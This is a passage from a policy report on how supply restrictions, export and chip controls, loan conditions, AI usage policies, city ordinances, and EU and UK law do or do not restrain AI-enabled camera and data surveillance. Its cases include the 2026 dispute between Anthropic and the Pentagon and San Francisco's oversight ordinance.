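The United States has also restricted what Chinese firms can sell to Americans. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, and in November 2022 the FCC, the communications regulator, stopped approving their new models. Dealers could still import models approved earlier. In October 2025 the FCC closed a separate gap that had let other companies' devices contain Hikvision and Huawei radio modules (FCC, 2025).

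On 26 June 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) banned the import and marketing of the older models too, agreeing with a Washington think tank that these were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones. This came more than five years after the FCC first listed the equipment as a security risk. Dealers had stock to sell in the meantime, and one installer told the FCC that Hikvision accounted for all of its revenue.

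The ban has large exceptions. It covers Hikvision and Dahua equipment only for certain purposes, such as public safety and the security of government buildings, so a dealer can still import an approved older camera for a corner shop. The ban on cameras that guard critical infrastructure is suspended until the FCC redefines "critical infrastructure", because a court threw out the old definition in 2024. Anyone who already owns a camera can keep using it.

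These rules are meant to protect Americans from Chinese spying, and may do so, but they don't protect people from their own police. A town that replaces a Hikvision camera with an American one can watch its residents just as closely. India has required internet-connected cameras to pass government security tests since April 2025, which has shifted sales from Chinese brands to Indian ones more than it has changed the number of cameras.

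### Europe's export rules

Under a European Union regulation in force since September 2021, a company needs a licence to export cyber-surveillance technology if the authorities tell it that the buyer may use the technology for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If the company itself knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.

The regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecoms systems. This definition fits phone interception tools much better than visible street cameras. Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines, facial recognition for stored video could qualify, but only if the product was specially designed for covert use. Most smart-city deals like Germany's 124 would therefore probably fall outside the rule.

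The test also relies heavily on the exporter, who has a commercial reason not to look closely at the customer. The Commission has to evaluate the whole regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, and could then propose a wider definition.

### Do chip controls reach the cameras?

American controls on AI chips score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Under rules from 2023, the main threshold is 4,800, with lower ones for some densely built chips. A typical camera chip might perform 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 32, which is 1/150 of the main threshold.

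Servers that analyse video don't need controlled chips either. Nvidia's T4, a card that became common for this work after its release in 2018, scores about 1,040. A blacklisted company such as Hikvision needs a licence even for chips this weak, but most foreign police forces don't.

Models that answer questions about whole scenes need more computing power. If a model with seven billion parameters breaks each frame into 500 pieces and performs two operations per parameter on each piece, a frame takes 7 trillion operations. A T4 running at 30% of its top speed could process between five and six frames a second. A city with 10,000 cameras would need about 30 of these cards to analyse one frame a minute from each camera, or about 1,800 to analyse one a second. Buying 1,800 cards would be expensive, but a government that spends $200 million on a safe city could easily afford them.

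Chip controls can slow the training of new models, which takes far more computing power than running them. They would delay camera surveillance only if police needed models that nobody outside the controlled countries could train or download.

### Conditions on loans

Finance meets more of the tests for whether supply can be restricted than cameras do. A few state banks make most of the large loans, and the borrower's finance ministry normally has to approve the debt before construction starts. In principle, a lender could require a privacy law, a published contract or a limit on facial recognition before releasing the money.

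China Eximbank is the most important lender for safe cities, and it has little reason to impose human rights conditions. Export-credit agencies in most rich countries follow common rules under an OECD arrangement, but China isn't a participant. Adding a human rights condition to the arrangement would mainly affect China's competitors.

The International Monetary Fund has some indirect influence because many of its lending programmes cap a government's new borrowing on ordinary commercial terms. The Fund usually exempts a loan only if the repayments, discounted at 5% a year, are worth at least 35% less than the amount lent. Repayments on the earlier example, a $250 million loan over 20 years at 2%, are worth about $191 million on that basis, or 24% less, so the loan would count towards the cap. But the Fund sets these limits to control debt, and it would treat a road loan on the same terms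 the same way.

Without cheap loans, many systems would probably still be built, but smaller. In the earlier example, the loan cut the system's effective price from $250 million to $162 million, so without it the government would get about a third less for the same money. The government could also get credit from the supplier or, as Kenya did, from a local phone company.

Development banks have more influence over identity registers, which can help several layers of infrastructure start identifying people at once. In 2020 the World Bank and European lenders agreed to provide $430 million for Nigeria's digital identity programme, and they reportedly made part of the money conditional on a data protection law. Nigeria passed one in 2023. The case suggests that a lender can get a government to adopt rules before the data is collected, although this law doesn't stop police from using the register.

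### Licences, updates and cloud services

A software supplier keeps some power over a system after selling it if the customer needs updates, new licences or the supplier's servers. Myanmar's internet filter came with three years of monthly updates from Geedge, and Flock runs the database behind its American cameras. Either company could make its system much less useful without touching the hardware, but it is difficult to find a supplier that wants to do this.

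Some American companies have voluntarily limited their sales. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of theirs to American police. Police could still buy the technology from specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC.

A cloud company can cut a customer off quickly, but only if it knows what the customer is doing. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated and disabled some of the unit's services in September. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the recordings within days of the first article. Microsoft's action made the surveillance harder but did not end it, and it depended on journalists discovering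 the recordings.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test of an AI company's usage policy began in the United States in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. His memorandum, published by the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, also called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

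Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Fortune (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that current law doesn't prohibit analysing purchased data in this way.

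The government objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use its model. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces the main statements. On 27 February President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations and had it designated a supply chain risk. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic could alter or disable the model during a war, and that its leaders had expected the military to call them for permission to make an exception.

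Two courts then ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Michael responded that the designation still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

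On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

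### What a usage policy can restrict

Anthropic's policy was a weak choke point, whoever wins in court. The California court found that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model it had delivered. That undercuts the government's fear of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic couldn't have known whether anyone was breaking its rule on surveillance.

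The Pentagon could also turn to other suppliers. OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February, one day after Trump's order. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Anthropic still kept some influence because of the quality of its models. In April, while the designation was still in effect, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited by the California court said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

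OpenAI's agreement suggests that a refusal may achieve something. The original text allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. This covers the gap Amodei had described, and public attention to the dispute may have helped to close it. According to OpenAI, the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

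OpenAI also runs the model on cloud servers with its own safety controls, which should let it check how the military uses it. If this works as described, it is a better way to enforce a policy. But the ban covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so software that collects Americans' data while searching for foreigners might not break it.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept (2026) obtained more than 400 pages on the military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but many were heavily redacted. In a separate report, The Intercept (2026) wrote that files from the same lawsuit show the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about its contractual safeguards.

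The surveillance limits in both companies' military terms protect Americans. Amodei explicitly supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Neither limit would protect someone in Pakistan whose phone an American agency monitors.

### Models that anyone can download

A usage policy is much harder to enforce once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately. The publisher can't see the prompts, withdraw downloaded copies or stop users from training the model not to refuse requests. A licence may still forbid surveillance, but to enforce it the publisher would have to find the user and sue, possibly in the courts of the government using the model.

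In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users appeared to be working on a social media monitoring tool for Chinese security services. They had used ChatGPT to help with the tool's code and sales material. The tool itself seemed to run at least partly on Llama, a downloadable model from Meta. OpenAI could see and stop their use of ChatGPT because it runs on OpenAI's servers, but Meta had no comparable way to switch off the tool.

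It is probably too late to withhold the models used for ordinary camera surveillance. Good face recognition networks have been free to download for years, and so has CLIP, the model that made it practical to search footage by typing a description. Restrictions might still matter for the most capable new models, which could combine camera, phone and bank records with less human help. Those restrictions would help only until a downloadable model could do the same work.

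### Technical standards

Standards are an attractive way to restrict supply because they affect many suppliers at once and apply before equipment is installed. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. ITU standards are voluntary, but governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy, partly because they lack the staff to write their own.

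A standard that matches one company's products can help that company win tenders. The standard can also make a function seem like a normal part of the equipment, for instance if the specification for a street camera includes a database of faces. But a buyer can ignore a standard, and Nairobi bought its cameras five years before the Financial Times report. The proposals are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of how the technology spread.

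The same process could produce safeguards, such as a standard requiring cameras to arrive with face matching switched off and to keep a tamper-proof log of each search. Democracies would have to send engineers to the standards meetings. American trade rules at first discouraged this, because companies feared that sharing technical information there with blacklisted firms might be illegal. Worried that the United States was losing influence, the Commerce Department exempted standards work involving Huawei in 2020 and other blacklisted firms in 2022.

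### The case against restricting supply

A supplier that leaves also loses the chance to set limits. After Geedge replaced Sandvine in Pakistan, the country's internet filter was no weaker, and Sandvine no longer had any say in how it worked. Any company can abuse this argument for staying by claiming that its replacement would be worse. The argument is convincing only if the supplier uses its position to set limits, for example by refusing certain functions or checking the search logs. A company may also refuse to take part in repression because it thinks doing so is wrong, whatever a competitor does.

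Governments' inconsistency about surveillance makes it harder to build the coalition that effective controls would need. The United States blacklisted Chinese firms in 2019 partly over high-technology surveillance in Xinjiang, then in 2026 punished an American company that wouldn't drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance. In 2020 Amnesty International found that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese security agencies or research bodies linked to them. The safeguards and courts in these countries differ greatly from China's, so the cases aren't equivalent, but a minister in Kampala who is told not to buy facial recognition can still point out that police in London are buying more of it.

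## Can rules on buying, linking and use restrain it?

Buyers can usually find another supplier, but they still have to obey their own country's law where someone enforces it. A council, parliament or court can intervene when an agency buys a system, switches on a function, links its records to others or searches for a person. Most experience so far is with rules on buying, mainly in American cities.

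### Votes before buying

Seattle began requiring council approval for surveillance equipment in 2013. Several months later, a local activist found that the police had submitted nothing. In 2016, reporters revealed that the police had secretly acquired Geofeedia, software that monitors social media posts and tracks users' locations. The city passed a stricter law in 2017.

Most later ordinances follow a model that the ACLU began promoting in 2016. Under it, a department describes the technology and its effects, proposes rules for its use, waits for the council to vote, and then reports regularly on what it did. Lawfare, a legal publication, reviewed 14 such ordinances. All required annual reports, and all but one let the council or another body reject a purchase. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that 25 places had some version of the law by 2021. Austin's council passed its own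 by ten votes to none in April 2026, according to the unofficial tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

In *New CCOPS on the Beat*, DeGroff and Cahn (2021) thought the laws were giving the public more insight into police technology and cities more control over it. A later audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), is less encouraging. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance gave departments until the end of that year to propose rules for the technology they already had. Six years later, 31 of those technologies still had no approved rules, including 22 owned by the police.

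The ordinance let departments keep using old equipment until the city's board of supervisors reached a decision, so the police lost nothing by waiting. The city also assigned only one full-time employee to administer the law. The district attorney and the sheriff together exempted 48 technologies by sending letters saying that compliance would obstruct their work. In 2024 voters loosened the rules for the police, who can now install public cameras without the board's approval and test new technology for a year before proposing any rules.

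Oakland's law is stricter on paper. The council has to consider advice from a privacy commission and find that the benefits of a technology outweigh its costs. But the commission consists of nine volunteers and has no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

Councils sometimes refuse or delay purchases. Nashville's council put off a decision on plate readers during months of debate in 2021. EFF reports that Oak Park, Illinois, cancelled eight Flock cameras after an audit found that the company lacked safeguards, and that two Oregon cities stopped using a combined 82. But a council can also turn down a contract in an ordinary budget vote, and nobody appears to have compared cities that have these ordinances with similar cities that don't, so it's unclear how many refusals the ordinances caused.

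San Diego's experience shows that a surveillance ordinance can leave gaps and that a council can still act. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article republished by the immigrant-rights group PANA, describes how the city agreed a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors for traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of them contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020 until the city had a surveillance ordinance, according to Cities Today.

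The city then installed a second system, with 500 cameras and Flock plate readers. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to end it. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members had changed their position around the time an officer came under suspicion of using the cameras to track a domestic violence victim. By noon the next day, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The ordinance hadn't prevented the purchase, but the council could still reverse it.

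In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's lawyers say that the council can't withdraw its approval of a surveillance technology once it has given it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU, which helped to write the ordinance, told the council that the drafters meant it to have that power, according to BINJ (2025). Approvals that expire after a few years would avoid this dispute.

A vote on purchases also misses equipment the city doesn't pay for, such as technology on a free trial or cameras funded by a state grant. *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a former police chief who advises cities to start by tracing the funding.

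Another approach is to make contracts public. Since 2011, most public contracts in Slovakia have taken effect only after they are published online, so the supplier as well as the government has a reason to publish them. Such laws usually exempt classified purchases, and a police force may try to classify a camera network. Still, publication would be a large change in the 11 African countries that the Institute of Development Studies examined in 2026. Wairagala Wakabi, one of the study's editors, says in CIVICUS's *AI* that even parliaments there rarely know how the systems work or who has access to the data. Kenya's parliament, however, did examine the Safaricom contract before approving it.

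### Approval before switching on

When a council approves a camera, it knows only what the camera can do at the time. A software update may later add face matching or search by typed description, and a changed setting can open a town's records to the whole country, as police in Mountain View discovered. Rules on buying don't cover any of this unless they also apply to new functions.

Boston's 2021 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use existing technology in a new way, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2021). San Francisco prohibits most departments from using facial recognition but lets them buy equipment that includes it, provided they leave it off. Liberty Investigates found that North Tyneside, one of the British councils that switched on face matching without consulting the public, put many of its cameras in housing blocks, where residents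 can hardly avoid them. A committee of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, has proposed guidance that would encourage consultation but wouldn't require it.

Writing a rule that covers the right functions is hard. A ban on facial recognition doesn't stop an officer from following someone across a city by searching camera footage for a yellow raincoat. A better rule would apply to any function that identifies people, follows them from camera to camera or sends their records to another agency, whatever the supplier calls it.

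Someone also has to check the settings, because a passer-by can't tell whether a camera is matching faces. A city could require the supplier to list each camera's active functions after every update and let an inspector confirm the list. San Jose does something similar for plate readers. In 2023, its privacy office reviewed access logs and accuracy to verify that the police were following their approved plan.

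Councils can't vote on every update. A city with 60 systems that each get a monthly update would face 720 decisions a year. San Jose deals with a similar problem by sorting proposed uses by risk. Its privacy office can approve the least intrusive ones alone, while the riskiest need public consultation and council review. San Francisco, by contrast, puts a device that anonymously counts park visitors through the same process as a drone with facial recognition. If updates were sorted as San Jose sorts uses, a bug fix could go through without a meeting, but switching on face matching would go to the council.

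### Limits on linking and storage

Combining sets of records can reveal things that none of them shows alone, even if an agency is allowed to hold each one. In February 2023, in a case about police software that searches across databases, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that automated analysis of data the police already held was a further intrusion and needed its own justification. The laws of Hesse and Hamburg allowed such analysis too easily, so the court struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. Police can still link records under the ruling, but only if a sufficiently specific danger justifies it.

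Oakland restricted a surveillance centre while it was still being built. The $10.9 million centre was meant to link more than 700 cameras with plate readers and gunshot sensors. In 2014, after protests, the council confined it to the port and airport and barred it from using facial recognition or plate readers. This was easier than separating the records would have been once detectives depended on searching them together.

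The rules differ sharply between layers. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018, American police have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past locations. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone companies store everybody's connection records. By contrast, the law requires banks to keep transaction records for years.

Plate readers face fewer limits in the United States. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days, but the majority based its decision on officers having attached a device to the car, which plate readers don't require. The San Francisco Controller's Office also cites a 2021 ruling that allowed federal agents to film a house from utility poles for 18 months without a warrant, although the judges expressed unease.

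Limits on how long plate records are stored can therefore matter a lot. Suppose a woman's car passes two plate readers on the way to the station every weekday and the same two on the way back. It passes another every Tuesday evening when she drives to a union meeting, and ten days ago it passed one near a demonstration. The table shows what police could find if they searched for her plate today.

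| What police could find | Storage for 30 days | Storage for 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from her commute | 80 to 88 | 4 to 12 |
| Trips to union meetings | 4 or 5 | At most 1 |
| The trip to the demonstration | Yes | No |
| Her car near a burglary five days ago | Yes | No |

Police can see that she goes to the meeting every week if they have 30 days of records. If they check on a random day and have only three days of records, they have a 43% chance of finding one trip and can't tell whether she goes regularly. They would also lose the burglary lead under the shorter limit if the owners were on holiday and reported the burglary late.

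But an officer who already suspects her can search every three days and save the results, rebuilding the whole month in ten searches. Short storage mainly protects people nobody suspected at the time. It also fails if another agency has copied the records, because they then last as long as anyone keeps a copy.

New Hampshire goes much further and requires police to delete a plate read within three minutes unless it triggers an alert. The system can still alert officers to a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where the car was the day before.

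### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live biometric identification in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

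An exception applies only if the country has passed its own law allowing it. Police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. London's approach in Croydon would probably not qualify, because using a watchlist of about 17,000 pictures is hard to describe as a search for specific people.

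Hesse has used the exceptions. It changed its police law and began live face matching around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025 to look for missing people, trafficking victims and people considered a terrorist threat.

Hungary tested the limits of Article 5 in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so it doesn't fit any of the exceptions for live use. The Act counts a search as live even after a short delay, to prevent evasion, which weakens any argument from the government that police compare still pictures afterwards. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June, and police later said they wouldn't punish participants, perhaps more because of the crowd's size than because of Article 5.

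The Act is much less strict about searches of stored footage. Police generally have to request authorisation within 48 hours of starting a search, but they don't need it for the first identification of a suspect based on verifiable facts. The Act exempts systems used only for national security, and it doesn't restrict one-to-one checks such as passport gates in this way.

The amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 don't change the exceptions for live identification, but they delay the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that searches stored footage for faces, from August 2026 to December 2027. A police force that can't meet the conditions for live use could record the crowd and search the footage the next day.

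### Britain's planned law

Britain has no law specifically for facial recognition, so police rely on their general powers, along with data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces then rewrote their policies and continued to use the technology.

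The government announced a specific law on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to show that each use is proportionate and based on intelligence, and the technology will need independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, but only in extreme cases. The framework should also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), so it could reach councils such as North Tyneside.

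Much depends on details the government hasn't settled. It says police should use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. In a busy part of London that is nearly always true, so the test would rule out little unless the code of practice makes it stricter. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what "proportionate" would mean in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough money. San Francisco's one employee suggests that funding matters as much as the definition.

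As of 17 November, the government hadn't put the bill before Parliament. Meanwhile, British Transport Police have begun a trial at London Underground stations, starting with Victoria in August. Immigration Enforcement has issued its own rules on watchlists and accuracy (McConvey, 2026, *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*). Webster has already seen differences in practice between police forces. Many agencies may depend on the system by the time Parliament votes on regulating it.

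### Speed and discretion

Police have reasonable objections to some of these rules. San Francisco took two years after passing its ordinance to approve its first set of rules for a technology, a long wait for a tool that could help with current cases. The city's district attorney and sheriff also argue that public reports would teach criminals how to avoid detection. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing in Britain, stresses that an officer makes the final decision about a match.

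The need for speed is a good argument for an emergency exception, and the need for secrecy for confidential review, but neither justifies leaving a permanent system without outside control. The exception in San Francisco's law lets a department use unapproved technology for up to seven days if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and requires a report to the board within 60 days. The audit found six such reports from the police, two of them late. The auditors suggest that the city could keep sensitive details private while still requiring rules and reports.

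How much discretion police should have is harder to settle. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police can reasonably say that the other 79 stops were useful checks, and that offenders who expect checks may behave better. But the software also scanned carnival-goers who weren't on any list. Webster points out that live facial recognition conflicts with freedom of movement and assembly as well as privacy, and protesters have more to fear from it than carnival-goers do. Officers shouldn't decide alone when scanning a crowd is worthwhile, because they see the arrests but rarely hear from people who stayed at home to avoid being scanned.

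Digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they consider minimum protections, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). Requiring someone outside the police to approve each search beforehand would address part of their concern and still allow urgent searches, since a judge can approve one in hours.

### Who can enforce the rules

Rules work better when breaking them has consequences. Several American ordinances let residents sue, and three let courts exclude evidence that police gathered in breach of the rules, according to NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. Excluding evidence gives police a reason to comply, since a breach could lose them the case, but it doesn't help people they watched and never charged. To sue, people first have to find out about a violation, and San Francisco gives the department 30 days to fix it before anyone can sue.

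The table compares the main limits by layer, with examples of what happens where courts and councils have little independence.

| Layer | Limits where institutions are independent | Common gap | Where they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Council votes, the EU's live ban | Functions switched on later | Moscow put facial recognition on all its cameras |
| Transport | Contract votes, storage limits | Sharing between agencies | A decree required face matching in the metro |
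| Telecoms | Warrants, limits on blanket storage | Location data sold by brokers | Senior Pakistani intelligence officers need no warrant |
| Payments | Court limits on disclosure | Banks have to monitor customers | Russia's central bank can see every digital rouble payment |

Even in a democracy, local approval covers only some of these layers. A city council can cancel a camera contract, but it can't change the national law on phone interception or bank monitoring. It may not control other police forces either, as San Francisco's exemptions for its sheriff show. An international court may not help if the government ignores it, as happened in Nikolay Glukhin's case in Russia.

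Almost none of the 11 African countries in the 2026 study has a law specifically on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update. Several, including Kenya and Nigeria, have general data protection laws, but Wakabi says none of the 11 has a legal framework that adequately balances security with rights. CMS's *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) reports that none of the countries assessed the risks to human rights before installing its system. The study recommends independent oversight bodies and laws that define permitted uses, limit storage and require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring.

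The researcher Bulelani Jili warns that new laws could be dangerous, because governments often use legislation to legitimise surveillance and criminalise ordinary people. Moscow's metro decree, for example, required surveillance instead of limiting it. Where courts won't rule against the police, a law permitting facial recognition "for public safety" may give officers legal cover without protecting anyone. People there are probably safer if the government never buys or links the system, as when Malawi turned down its safe city project, than if it buys one and promises to follow rules.
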